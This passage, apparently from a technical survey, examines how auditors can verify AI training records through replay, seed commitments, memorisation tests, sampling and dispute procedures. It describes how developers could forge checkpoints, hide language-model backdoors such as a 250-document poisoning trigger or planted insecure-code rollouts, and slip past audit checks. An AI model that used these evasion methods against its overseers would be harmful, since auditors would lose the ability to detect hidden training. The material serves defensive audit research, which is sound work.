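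Even a good tolerance sometimes rejects honest work. When Su and colleagues reused one calibration for other datasets, settings and GPUs, the check wrongly rejected 0.055 percent of honest stretches on average and 1.1 percent in the worst case. If the rejections are independent, an auditor who checks 100 honest stretches has about a 5 percent chance of at least one false alarm at the average rate and about a 67 percent chance at the worst rate. One failed stretch is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove cheating. Choi and colleagues suggest re-running the stretch several times to see whether the recorded checkpoint is still an outlier.

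A provider could also stay within the tolerance at every step and let the small deviations add up. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) sets a limit on the total. The provider must commit to each step before a hidden random draw determines whether it will be checked, and the checker measures the deviation in every step drawn. If one step in ten is checked, the total deviation over a run stays below a calculated budget with 95 percent probability. The calculation holds even if the provider's deviations don't resemble the noise in an honest run.

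### Faithfulness and uniqueness

Choi and colleagues distinguish two properties an auditor needs from a training record. Faithfulness means that the checkpoints came from training on the stated data. Uniqueness means that the developer can't find other data that would lead to the same weights.

Replay tests only faithfulness. In the one-weight model, example A (x = 2, y = 6) moves the weight from 1 to 1.8, and so does an example with x = 1 and y = 9. A developer who had trained on A could report the other example instead, and every replay would match exactly.

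This is much harder in a large network, because the gradient has an entry for every weight and all the entries have to match. According to Fang and colleagues, ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, while each of its training images consists of only 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255, so changing one image can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible updates. A tolerance makes forgery easier, since the update only has to come close.

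A forger could also choose the initial weights. In the crudest version, the developer claims that random initialization happened to produce the finished model. The forged record then requires no real training, so auditors need rules about how a run may begin.

Proof-of-learning had another weakness as a basis for safety audits. It was designed to make forgery take more work than honest training, which is enough to discourage a thief. *PoLO* (2025), which replaces checkpoints with a chain of watermarks that the developer embeds during training, has the same aim. Forging its record took 1.1 to 4 times as long as making an honest one. A developer hiding dangerous training data might willingly spend four times as long. Choi and colleagues therefore want a check to withstand any computationally feasible forgery, however much work it takes.

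### How researchers forged records

The first successful attack came within months. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) showed that someone with only the final model and the training data could forge a record that passed the check, using much less computation than honest training.

Fang and colleagues found that this result depended on lenient settings. In one test, the attack worked with stretches of 100 steps and a tolerance of 10 percent, but failed when they reduced both by a factor of ten. They couldn't get another of the proposed attacks to work at all. But their own forgeries passed under many different settings and took a fraction of the computation that the earlier attacks needed.

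These forgeries exploited two weaknesses. First, the tolerance was looser than necessary during parts of the run, which is a limit of near matching itself. Second, the auditor routinely checked the largest updates, which let the forger decide which steps would be checked. The auditor can easily fix this second weakness by choosing steps at random after the developer has committed to the record.

Other researchers forged the data instead of the checkpoints. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) considers a company that is supposed to remove one person's data from a model by retraining without it. The company could instead keep the model and edit the record, replacing each batch that contained the data with another that gives nearly the same update. Large batches make this easier, because the average gradient over many examples depends less on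 which examples they are. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) applies the same idea to a company accused of training on a particular example. The company could use a forged record to deny the accusation.

A training record that matches a replay only within a tolerance can't prove that a text was absent from the training data. A safety auditor therefore couldn't use such a record to confirm a developer's claim that it left out all texts on writing software exploits.

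However, the known forgeries are less convincing than they first seemed. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) compared the errors of honest replays with those of forged batches for several kinds of network. The forgeries' errors were larger, often by several orders of magnitude, so an auditor who set the tolerance no higher than the honest replays' error would have caught them. This seems a strong defence against the attacks that existed in 2024, though it doesn't rule out better ones.

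*The Measure of Deception* (2025) finds that data points that could stand in for another at a single training step are rare, but it leaves open whether a forger could deviate at one step and correct the resulting error several steps later. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes choosing batches with publicly verifiable randomness, so a developer can't pick convenient ones. This doesn't help when the dataset contains a gradient replica, a different example that produces the same gradient, so the method adds a separate test for those.

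A forger can hide a single example by replacing only a few batches. Hiding a whole topic is harder because the forger has to find a replacement that passes the check for every batch in which the topic appeared. Forgery is therefore a bigger concern for a person who wants one document deleted than for an auditor checking whether the training data contained a large collection of dangerous texts.

### Committing before training

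Choi and colleagues' main defence against a second dataset is to take away the developer's choice of starting weights and data order. The developer hashes every example in the dataset and then hashes the results together to get the seed for the run:

s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r )

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the examples, ∘ joins strings end to end, and r is a number the developer picks. Public random generators then turn s into the initial weights and the order of the data.

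Suppose the developer trains on the full dataset and later claims to have used a filtered one. Removing even one example changes s, and with it the initial weights and the entire order, so the recorded checkpoints don't fit the new order. The developer also can't design an example to push the weights in a particular direction, because the whole dataset has to be final before anyone knows what the weights will be when that example comes up. Other values of r give other orders, but the developer can find a convenient one only by trial and error.

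This defence seems good for pretraining, where it adds almost no overhead. A developer that receives data in large instalments can compute a new seed for each one. The defence doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates the data during the run.

Timestamped hashes of the checkpoints show that a record existed by a certain date, which limits how long a forger had to work on it. Su and colleagues, like *ReplayAudit*, draw the stretches of training to check only after the provider has committed to its record at the end of the run. The provider could already have falsified the record by then, and publishing hashes throughout the run would leave less time to do so.

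*SciCheck* (2026) does this once per epoch, which is one pass through the data. The developer publishes a single Merkle root for the epoch's checkpoints and then keeps only the stretches selected for checking. This saves a lot of disk space, because the developer never stores more than one epoch of checkpoints. But if a safety problem comes to light a year later, auditors can't go back and check a stretch that wasn't selected.

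### The memorisation test

Choi and colleagues also found a test that needs little enough compute to run on every stretch. The test relies on how models memorise text. Just after training on a text, a model predicts it a little better than similar texts it hasn't seen, and this advantage fades over the following steps.

They measure it as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on text d

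where both losses come from the model with weights W. Suppose that at one checkpoint the average loss on held-out texts is 3.25 and the loss on text d is 3.23, so M is 0.02. At the next checkpoint the losses are 3.20 and 3.05, so M is 0.15. The jump of 0.13 suggests that the model trained on d in between.

The effect is small and noisy, so one text is weak evidence, but an auditor can combine many. To test the stated data order, the auditor finds the median jump for texts from the entire dataset and counts how many texts from one stretch exceed it. If the stated order is false, about 50 of 100 texts should exceed the median, and the chance that 65 or more do is below 1 in 500.

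The auditor can use a similar count to estimate how much of the stated data the developer might have skipped. The auditor first finds the level that 10 percent of jumps for held-out texts fall below. If only 1 percent of the stretch's texts fall below that level, the developer skipped at most about a tenth of the stretch's texts (1 percent divided by 10 percent). If 5 percent do, the developer could have skipped half, and the auditor should replay the stretch.

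The main experiment trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model for 18,000 steps, with a checkpoint saved every 1,000 steps. On average, memorisation of the data used between two checkpoints was highest at the second of them. The same pattern appeared in Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the exact data order, and it was clearer at 1 billion parameters than at 70 million. The pattern was weaker near the end of training, when the updates are smaller.

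The test exposed two kinds of false record. In the first, the developer joins the beginning of one run to the end of another, so the later checkpoints show no trace of the earlier data. In the second, the developer invents intermediate checkpoints by blending two real ones. The blended checkpoints can have a smooth loss curve, but they lack the jumps seen in a real run.

It also takes only about 1.3 percent of the original training compute, not counting any replay. The auditor needs four sets of losses, each on 1 percent of the data, and computing a loss takes about a third as much compute as a training step on the same text.

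An auditor needs a text to test whether a model memorised it, so a developer can train on everything in the record and on secret material as well. Choi and colleagues relied on replay to catch such additions. When they added 5 percent programming code, or 50 percent more ordinary web text, to a single stretch of training, the replayed weights differed from the recorded ones by clearly more than usual. They conceded that a modest addition to a few stretches would escape detection, and that the method can't yet detect backdoors. The method is better at catching skipped data than added data, though safety auditors usually care more about what a developer secretly added.

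### What changed in 2025 and 2026

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed a proof-of-learning that withstands attack as an unsolved problem. Newer experiments have confirmed that the memorisation test is weak. When it was the only check, Su and colleagues' hidden push changed 86 percent of targeted answers in the language model, the same share as with no check. They used their own version of the test on stretches of only ten steps, so the comparison is a little unfair, but the result agrees with what Choi and colleagues had predicted.

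Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, also found that the memorisation test can't reliably detect added data. They replace it with a fingerprint of the weights at every step and a replay of a random 1 percent of steps. To make the fingerprint, the training program multiplies each weight matrix by a much smaller fixed matrix and hashes the result. This is far quicker than hashing or saving every weight.

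The fingerprint of the weights at the end of one step has to match the fingerprint at the start of the next, so a developer can't insert an undeclared update between them. Changing only a few weights would change the fingerprint. To preserve it, a developer would have to change many weights, which makes the change easier to detect in a replay. Liu and Sharma tried to design such changes for a model with 100 million parameters, and their check detected every one that had a meaningful effect on the model's outputs.

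The system was tested on models of up to 2 billion parameters. It almost always detected added, skipped and substituted data when the amount was large enough for a realistic poisoning attack and the changes were spread evenly over the run. For the largest model, training took at most 19 percent longer and used at most 11 percent more memory.

The result is impressive, but the fast version runs its checks on the developer's own computers, in a disguised program that Liu and Sharma assume the developer can't alter or imitate. That assumption may be good enough for research leaderboards, which they built the system for, but it is a poor one for a leading AI company with skilled engineers and a strong reason to cheat. Cryptographic proofs could replace the disguised program, but Liu and Sharma chose the program because it is faster.

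### What an exact match settles

A replay that matches bit for bit ends the argument about tolerances. Suliman and colleagues report a proof by Baluta and colleagues that the existing ways of forging data can't reach zero error, so an auditor who accepts no error at all would reject them. In practice, one secret example added to a replayed stretch would almost certainly show up as well, however little it changed the weights. (Rounding logs still leave a little slack.)

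An exact match doesn't guarantee a unique batch, since two different batches can in principle give the same gradient. But Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding a second batch made of valid training examples may be computationally infeasible, even for simple models. Although unproved, this conjecture, combined with a seed that depends on the dataset, makes a forged dataset look like a small risk compared with cheating methods that need no forgery.

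One way to forge a training record is to leave out the beginning. Suppose a developer trains a model on dangerous material, then continues on harmless data and records only the second part, claiming that its initial weights were random. Every recorded step would replay perfectly. Jia and colleagues' statistical test would usually catch this, since ResNet-20's weights stopped looking random after about seven steps. However, Choi and colleagues warn that such tests are loose enough that a forger could choose weights that pass them. If the initial weights have to come from the committed seed, the auditor can generate them and compare every bit.

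An undeclared second run is harder to deal with. If the developer releases the model from that run, an auditor can detect the switch by comparing the released weights with the record's last checkpoint. But the developer could also use the undeclared model to write training texts for the declared one, and a replay would not reveal this because it confirms only which texts were used, not where they came from. The declared run could therefore have a genuine record, a proper seed and timestamps from the first day, and still depend on a model that no auditor has seen.

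To find such a run, an auditor needs evidence from outside the developer's record. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips that occasionally save either a snapshot of their memory, which holds part of the model's weights, or just a short hash of that memory. Ideally, the chip would sign the snapshot to show that it is authentic. The developer would then have to produce a training record that accounts for the snapshots. The paper's June 2025 estimate was that this kind of logging was one to five years away.

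Suppose 1,000 chips each log one hash a day for 30 days, and the declared run accounts for 24,000 of the 30,000 hashes. The developer would have to explain the other 6,000, which might come from abandoned experiments, from serving customers or from a run it didn't declare. Exact replay is especially useful here because the auditor can re-run the training up to a snapshot, hash the same piece of the weights and compare the two hashes. If the replay only nearly matched the original run, the hashes would differ completely, so the chips would have to save the weights themselves.

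Chips that the auditor doesn't know about would leave no snapshots to explain, so the auditor would need other methods to find those chips. Monitoring a data centre's network traffic helps only if the auditor knows that the data centre exists.

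## How much of a run an auditor must replay

An auditor who can replay any step exactly still has to decide how many steps to replay. Replaying even the Open-1B run in full would take one H100 an estimated 2.4 years. Checking a few hundred random steps is usually enough to find cheating that affects at least 1 percent of the steps. The auditor will probably miss a change confined to a single step unless they replay the whole run.

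### Checking a random sample

Suppose that a share p of the recorded steps are false, meaning that a replay of them wouldn't match. An auditor who replays one random step has a chance of 1 − p of missing the problem. The chance of missing it n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so

chance of finding at least one false step = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the steps are false, an auditor who checks 10 steps at random will find a false one about 10 percent of the time. Checking 100 steps raises that to 63 percent, and checking 300 raises it to 95 percent. If 0.1 percent are false, it takes about 3,000 checks to reach 95 percent. If p is the fraction of steps that are false, reaching 95 percent takes about 3/p checks, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

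After 300 checks without a mismatch, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 percent of the steps are false. This means that a record with more false steps than that would have failed at least 95 times out of 100, not that the developer is honest with 95 percent probability.

The total number of steps doesn't appear in the formula, so 300 checks are as informative for a run of a million steps as for a run of 80,000. In a short run, sampling does slightly better than the formula predicts, because the auditor never picks the same step twice. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, a system for auditing companies that fine-tune models for clients, give the exact chance of missing every false block of training:

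C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

Here N is the number of blocks, k is how many are false, n is how many the auditor checks, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a set of a items. In their example, 100 of 1,000 blocks are false, and checking 10 gives about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one false block.

A larger run needs the same number of checks, but each check takes more compute because the model and batches are larger. The same share of a larger run also leaves more text unchecked. For Open-1B, 0.1 percent of the run is 81 steps, or about 380 million tokens, compared with 18 billion tokens for a run on 18 trillion.

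*SciCheck* reports a test of the formula on networks with up to 500,000 parameters. A forger trained honestly for part of the run and invented the rest, and the auditor replayed ten random stretches.

| Share of the run invented | Forgeries predicted to pass, at most | Forgeries that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49 percent comes from one type of network, where 22 of 45 forgeries passed. In 21 of those, none of the ten stretches the auditor replayed fell in the invented part, which was mostly bad luck. In the other, the auditor did replay a partly invented stretch, but its error was within the tolerance. The formula doesn't account for this case because it assumes that a false step always fails its check. If false steps fail only half the time, the auditor needs about twice as many checks.

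### Keeping the choice unpredictable

The auditor should choose which steps to replay only after the developer has committed to the whole record, because earlier choices can help the developer predict which steps will go unchecked. *SciCheck* describes a scheme with a fixed number of checks, announced one epoch at a time. After the last check is announced, the developer can fabricate the rest of the run without risk. A better rule is to decide independently for each stretch whether to check it, with the same probability every time, so that the developer can't use past choices to predict future ones.

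The auditor must also check that the stretches form a single run ending at the released model. To do this, the auditor compares the hash at the end of each stretch with the hash at the start of the next, and the last hash with the released model's hash. This takes so little computing that the auditor can do it for the entire run.

Sampling can take a lot of compute if the developer keeps few checkpoints, because the auditor must replay not only the chosen step but also every step since the last checkpoint before it. Checking 1,000 random steps of Open-1B this way would mean replaying about 40 percent of the run. The developer can instead recreate the state just before the chosen step and give it to the auditor, who compares its hash with the one recorded during training and then replays only that step. Jin and colleagues use a similar method.

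### A backdoor small enough to miss

Jin and colleagues point out that random checks are least likely to catch a cheat who packs the changes into as few blocks as possible. This is a serious problem for safety audits because planting a backdoor can take very little data.

The best evidence comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, and was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

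A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

Replay can expose planted documents only if they are missing from the record, for example because an employee secretly added them to the run. Souly and colleagues were mainly concerned with outsiders who plant documents on the public web. If the developer unknowingly trained on those documents, replay can't expose them, because they are part of the record.

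The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000. A typical Open-1B step covers 4.72 million tokens, so all 250 would fit in less than a tenth of one step. The table shows how often checking 1,000 random steps, out of the 80,957 in the run, would include at least one poisoned step.

| Steps that contain poisoned documents | Chance that 1,000 checks include one |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.2% |
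| 10 | 12% |
| 50 | 46% |
| 250 | 96% |

Souly and colleagues' attack is closest to the last row, because they scattered the documents at random. An auditor who can replay steps exactly would probably catch it. Souly and colleagues did not show that 250 documents would work in a single step. In a separate experiment with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, planting a backdoor took more poisoned examples when each batch contained many of them. They suggest this is because the model has to take several training steps on the poisoned data. Further training on clean data also weakened the backdoor, and they didn't test whether one would survive realistic post-training.

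However, a dishonest developer could also confine the change to one step by training the backdoor into a copy of the model over many steps, then putting the copy's weights into the main run. Only one recorded step would fail to match when replayed. The change might show up as an unusually large update, so an auditor should check the largest updates as well as random ones.

Jin and colleagues argue that sampling can deter cheating even when the chance of detection is modest, because getting caught once would permanently destroy trust. At a 1.2 percent chance of detection, though, the penalty for getting caught would have to be about 80 times the backdoor's value to the developer. The developer could also plausibly blame a mismatch on a hardware error. If hardware errors stayed in a record at the rate Google found, about 3 in every 20,000 steps, 1,000 checks would have about a 14 percent chance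 of hitting one, far higher than the chance of hitting a single poisoned step.

An auditor can replay less of a run by checking for a particular kind of cheating. Jin and colleagues built a system that divides each step by layers, so an auditor looking for poisoned data can replay only the first few layers, where the text enters the model, at every step. This takes much less computation than a full replay, but it would miss tampering in later layers. It also requires the provider to store the values that pass between blocks of layers. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the stored data took 206 gigabytes per 2,048 training examples. At that rate, a run with as many examples as Open-1B has windows would need about 10 petabytes.

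### Replaying everything and settling the dispute

An auditor can reliably find a single false step only by replaying the whole run. If the auditor reports a mismatch, everyone else needs a way to tell whether the developer cheated or the auditor is wrong. Srivastava and colleagues describe a procedure for this, adapted from work on blockchains.

The auditor trains the model again from the developer's data and settings, hashes the weights at the same checkpoints, and builds a Merkle tree from the hashes. If the tree's root matches the developer's, the audit ends. If the roots differ, the two sides search for the point where their runs diverged.

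Suppose there are eight checkpoints. The two sides agree on the initial weights but have different hashes for checkpoint 8. They compare checkpoint 4, which matches, so the problem must come later. Checkpoint 6 differs, and checkpoint 5 matches. Both sides therefore started the stretch from checkpoint 5 to checkpoint 6 with the same weights and ended it with different ones, so at least one of them computed it incorrectly. A judge re-runs only that stretch to find out who.

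Each comparison halves the disputed range. If both sides have hashes for all 80,957 steps of Open-1B, they need at most 17 comparisons to narrow the dispute to a single step, because 2¹⁷ (131,072) exceeds 80,957. A developer who refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit.

*Verde*, by Gensyn, reduces the work further. Hashing a large model after every step is slow: for a model with 8 billion parameters, hashing the weights and optimizer state once took about 15 seconds on an ordinary processor. Each side therefore records only N checkpoints at first. After finding the first stretch on which they disagree, they re-run it with N more closely spaced checkpoints, and so on until they reach a single step. The share of the run that each side has to repeat is

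1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

This is about 5 percent for N = 20 and 1 percent for N = 100. For Open-1B with N = 100, the disputed range would shrink from 80,957 steps to about 810, then about 8, then one.

The referee doesn't have to repeat even that one step. A training step is a long list of operations, such as matrix multiplications, and each side hashes the inputs and outputs of every operation. The referee finds the first entry on which the two lists differ, and then there are three possibilities:

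1. The sides list different operations. The referee checks which one the agreed model design requires.
2. The inputs differ. The referee asks each side to prove that its input came from the agreed checkpoint or from an earlier operation on which they agree.
3. Only the outputs differ. The referee computes that one operation.

Gensyn estimates that this takes about a hundredth of the compute needed to run the model. If the developer had secretly added 250 documents to one step, the search would find that step. The developer could either reveal inputs that aren't in its record or keep claiming an output that the recorded inputs don't produce.

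The procedure works only if honest replays match bit for bit, since otherwise the search would find nothing but a harmless rounding difference. *Verde* therefore depends on RepOps, the library that Gensyn later used for Open-1B. These are the measured slowdowns compared with PyTorch:

| Task | GPU | Extra time with RepOps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model | A100 | 67% |
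| Training the same model | T4, an older and smaller GPU | 374% |
| Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights | A100 | 126% |

The 67 percent is much lower than Open-1B's slowdown of 5.2 to 6.8 times, but it comes from tests on a single GPU with 32-bit numbers. Ordinary 16-bit training is much faster than 32-bit training, so a developer who switched from 16-bit training to this version of RepOps would probably lose more speed than the table shows.

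The developer and the auditor must each do at least one complete training run. Gensyn estimates the overall cost at less than ten times that of ordinary training, compared with at least 10,000 times for cryptographic proofs. Srivastava and colleagues imagine a client who calls in an auditor after noticing a model behave suspiciously. A well-hidden backdoor would not raise suspicion, so somebody would have to pay for the second run routinely in safety audits.

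Both procedures also assume that at least one party doing the full computation is honest. If the only auditor colludes with the developer, their hashes match and the search never begins. The same happens if a lazy auditor copies the developer's hashes. To prevent copying, the developer could commit to its hashes but not reveal them until the auditor has submitted its own.

### Dividing the replay among many auditors

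Many auditors could also share a full replay, as *OPEN-1B* proposes. Together, they would have to replay about 810 intervals between consecutive checkpoints.

Letting volunteers choose stretches at random would be wasteful. After 810 replays, about 300 stretches would still be unaudited, and covering all of them would take about 5,900 replays on average. Letting volunteers choose freely is risky, because a dishonest developer could pose as a volunteer and certify the stretch that contains the backdoor.

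It would be better to assign the stretches at random, after the developer has committed to its record, and to give each one to several auditors. Suppose one auditor in five is dishonest or lazy and three auditors replay each stretch. The chance that all three are dishonest or lazy is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, so a single poisoned step would almost certainly get at least one honest check. An honest auditor who found a mismatch could then use the dispute procedure to prove it. The auditors together would do the work of three full replays, but each would do only a small part of it.

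| Method | Total replay work | Chance of finding one false step in Open-1B | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling 1,000 random steps | 1.2% of the run | 1.2% | The developer can't predict the choice |
| Full replay with a dispute procedure | At least one whole run | Close to 100% | At least one party that replays everything is honest |
| Divided auditing, three auditors per stretch | Three whole runs | About 99% | At least four in five auditors are honest, and assignment is random |

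Full replay is more practical for fine-tuning, which usually needs far less computing than pretraining. Fine-tuning can also introduce backdoors. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on poisoned data, the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data a hundredfold.

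## Replaying reinforcement learning and other post-training

An auditor can replay fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples the same way as pretraining, because the examples exist before the run starts. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own training data during the run, which makes it much harder to record everything that affected the weights.

### One step of reinforcement learning

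Each step of reinforcement learning starts with rollouts, in which the model answers a set of prompts, usually several times each. A grader then scores every answer. The grader can be a program that runs tests, another model or a person. The training program then changes the weights to make the high-scoring answers more likely.

In a simplified version of GRPO, a common method, the program takes each answer's score and subtracts the average score for the same prompt. The result is the answer's advantage, A. The update is

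w_new = w_old + η · average of (A · gradient of log p)

where p is the probability the model gave to the answer and η is the learning rate.

Suppose the model answers "What is 17 × 24?" four times and gets it right once. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the advantages are 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. If a rounding difference changes one word in the middle of the correct answer and the model ends up at 398 instead of 408, all four scores and advantages are zero, so this question has no effect on the weights. Rounding differences change the weights slightly in pretraining, and in reinforcement learning they can also change what the model trains on.

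Many runs now train models to use tools. LMSYS's *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a system for such runs. To train a coding agent, Miles gives each attempt at a task its own sandbox, an isolated environment where the model runs commands, edits files and reads the results. A test suite then checks whether the attempt succeeded.

Some rollouts take much longer than others, so Miles updates the weights using whichever have finished while the rest continue. LMSYS demonstrated this on a model with 744 billion parameters, using 32 GPUs to generate rollouts and 32 to train. The weights used to generate rollouts were on average 1.7 steps behind the newest ones. A long rollout can start under one version of the weights and finish under another.

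### What the record has to hold

A record of such a run needs several things that a pretraining record doesn't:

| Item | Why a replay needs it |
| --- | --- |
| Rollouts, stored as exact tokens | The same text can correspond to different tokens |
| The seed for each rollout and the version of the weights behind each token | The auditor needs both to generate the rollout again |
| Scores and the exact version of the grader | A new grader can score the same answer differently |
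| Tool replies | A website may return something else next time |
| Which rollouts went into each update, in what order, and which ones the developer discarded | Arrival order depends on how fast each machine happened to run |
| Changes that staff made during the run | A new prompt set, grader or setting affects every later step |

Storing text instead of tokens can cause training errors even when no one audits the run. Between turns, software converts the model's tokens to text, runs any tool the model called, and converts everything back to tokens. The new tokens can differ from the originals, so the model may be trained on a context it never received. Miles avoids this by keeping the original tokens. Some models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. For these models, Miles also records which experts handled each token and uses the same ones in training,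 because a tiny numerical difference could otherwise send the token to a different expert.

Rollouts take up little space. Each update in LMSYS's demonstration used a batch of 64 rollouts, with at most about 65,000 tokens each. At four bytes per token, that is no more than 17 megabytes per step. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) describes archiving the rollouts from an entire 1,000-step run of a 4-billion-parameter model, with 4,096 rollouts per step, and then training a model on them in their original order. The second run used a different update rule, so it wasn't an exact replay.

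Regenerating a rollout also requires the weights that produced it. A developer can save these at every step in much less space by storing only the bytes that changed. LMSYS reports that consecutive steps often change only a small fraction of a model's stored bytes. In one run, the changes took up at most 0.83 gigabytes per step, compared with 62.4 gigabytes for the full weights. At that rate, a thousand steps would need less than a terabyte instead of about 62. The developer would still need ordinary checkpoints with the optimizer state to replay the updates.

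Changes by staff are easier to leave out of the record, whether by accident or on purpose. If somebody misconfigures a grader and fixes it three days later, the record has to contain the faulty version and the steps that used it. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* proposes a signed, append-only log for AI systems that improve themselves. It would record every change a system makes to its own training code and every dataset it generates or selects for its own use. A similar log could record changes by people. Replay would expose some missing entries, such as a new learning rate, because the weights would stop matching. It wouldn't expose missing entries for new instructions to human raters, because those instructions affect the weights only through the raters' scores.

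### Storing the rollouts or generating them again

The simplest way to replay reinforcement learning is to treat the stored rollouts and scores as a fixed dataset and repeat only the updates. The auditor can then use the same methods as for pretraining, including exact replay of random steps. In a more demanding design, the auditor also generates and grades the rollouts again.

| | Repeat only the updates | Regenerate the rollouts too |
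| --- | --- | --- |
| What the auditor checks | The weights follow from the recorded rollouts and scores | The recorded model also wrote the rollouts, and the recorded grader scored them |
| What the auditor takes on trust | Rollouts, scores and tool replies | Human ratings and replies from outside services |
| What has to be reproducible | Training | Training, generation and automatic grading |

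If an auditor repeats only the updates, a developer can cheat by adding answers the model never wrote. Suppose the developer wants its model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. It could write such answers itself, record them as rollouts and give them high scores, and every update would still match on replay. If the grader is a program, the auditor can run it on the stored answers with little compute to look for false scores. But this check would miss a planted answer that passes the grader's tests.

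An auditor who regenerates the rollouts would notice that the recorded model gives different answers. The developer could still try many seeds and keep one that produces the answer it wants. To prevent this, each rollout's seed should be computed from its place in the run and a number the developer committed to beforehand. The developer also needs a fixed rule for discarding rollouts, because generating 100 answers and keeping the most convenient ones has much the same effect as choosing the seed.

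Tool replies are only partly reproducible. Miles starts each attempt in a fresh sandbox built from that task's own image, so an auditor with the image could repeat most commands and get the same results. Replies that depend on the time or a live website would differ, so the auditor has to feed the model the stored replies, which a developer could have made up. Human ratings are even harder to reproduce. An auditor could ask other people to rate the same answers, but honest raters often disagree.

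Late rollouts cause a smaller problem. If the auditor starts from the checkpoint at step 500, and some of the rollouts in the next update began under the weights from step 498, the auditor also needs those older weights and the exact token at which each rollout switched to newer ones. Running the machines again can't reproduce the order in which rollouts arrived, but a short log of that order is enough to replay it.

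### Why the same prompt gets different answers

Regenerating a rollout requires reproducing every token exactly, because a model bases each new token on the ones before it. This can easily fail, even when the software is set to always choose the most likely token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported giving a language model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with this setting and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

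*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) traced one such split to a change in the model's score for one token, from 24.625 to 24.5. This put another token ahead and changed the rest of the answer. The paper also found that changing how the software grouped requests altered the model's tool call for 2 of 188 queries. In a reinforcement learning run, a different tool call can lead to a different reply and a different score.

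According to Thinking Machines Lab, a server can give different results for the same request mainly because the batch size varies. The server processes many requests together, and the number changes as new ones arrive and others finish. The software splits up sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. Suppose attention has to add up contributions from 1,000 earlier tokens. When the GPU has few other requests to process, the software might split this sum into four parts of 250 to keep the processing units busy. With many requests, it might not split the sum at all. The server would give identical results if it received the same requests in the same batches, but a rollout's batch depends on what else is running at the time.

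### Two ways to deal with the batch

One solution is to record the batches. *ScaleRLT* (2026) tests this on looped transformers, models that pass each token through the same layers several times. Repeating the recorded batches reproduced the original probabilities exactly in all 167 of its tests, including 36 in which batches shrank because some answers finished early. Processing each request alone never gave an exact match when the original batch had held two or more. Recording batches doesn't slow generation, but an auditor who wants to check one rollout has to recompute the others in its batch as well. (Emulating the original order of additions, as in Cankaya's work on inference, also depends on knowing the batch sizes.)

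The other solution is to make each answer independent of its batch. Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add up the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. For attention, the kernels split each sum into parts of a fixed size, rather than fixing the number of parts. A sum over 1,000 tokens always becomes three parts of 256 and one of 232, even when another split would be faster. For matrix multiplication, the kernels use the same configuration for all matrix shapes.

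With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The model was Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 235 billion parameters. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* misidentifies it as the much smaller Qwen3-8B, which Thinking Machines Lab used for a separate speed test. In that test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, which is 61.5 percent more time, or about 38 percent less throughput. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* describes the 61.5 percent as a loss of throughput, which makes the slowdown look much larger than it was.

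LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller slowdown after adding these kernels to SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. Generation took 24 to 46 percent longer (34.35 percent on average), or about 26 percent less throughput on average. These tests used Qwen3-8B on a single GPU. *Detent* tested larger models spread over four GPUs and found that the delay per token in SGLang's deterministic mode was 1.6 to 6.3 times normal, partly because requests queued up under heavy load.

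*Detent* offers a faster method, based on the observation that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. Results vary because the software switches between kernels, or between settings for the same kernel, as the batch changes. Detent finds the few values that determine those choices and fixes them before generation starts. When tuned for each workload, it took 4 to 17 percent longer per token than ordinary software. In a separate test of reinforcement learning rollouts, throughput was 8 to 16 percent below normal. For each of three models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, the researchers repeated 512 rollouts in different batches, and all 512 came out identical.

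Another approach is to keep the standard kernels and always give them inputs of the same shape. *CoRun* (2026) does this by padding the batch. BlockLock also fixes the shape but lets requests share more of the work. Qi and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 1 percent compared with ordinary batching in PyTorch. But their guarantee holds only for one batch size, so the auditor would have to use the developer's batch size.

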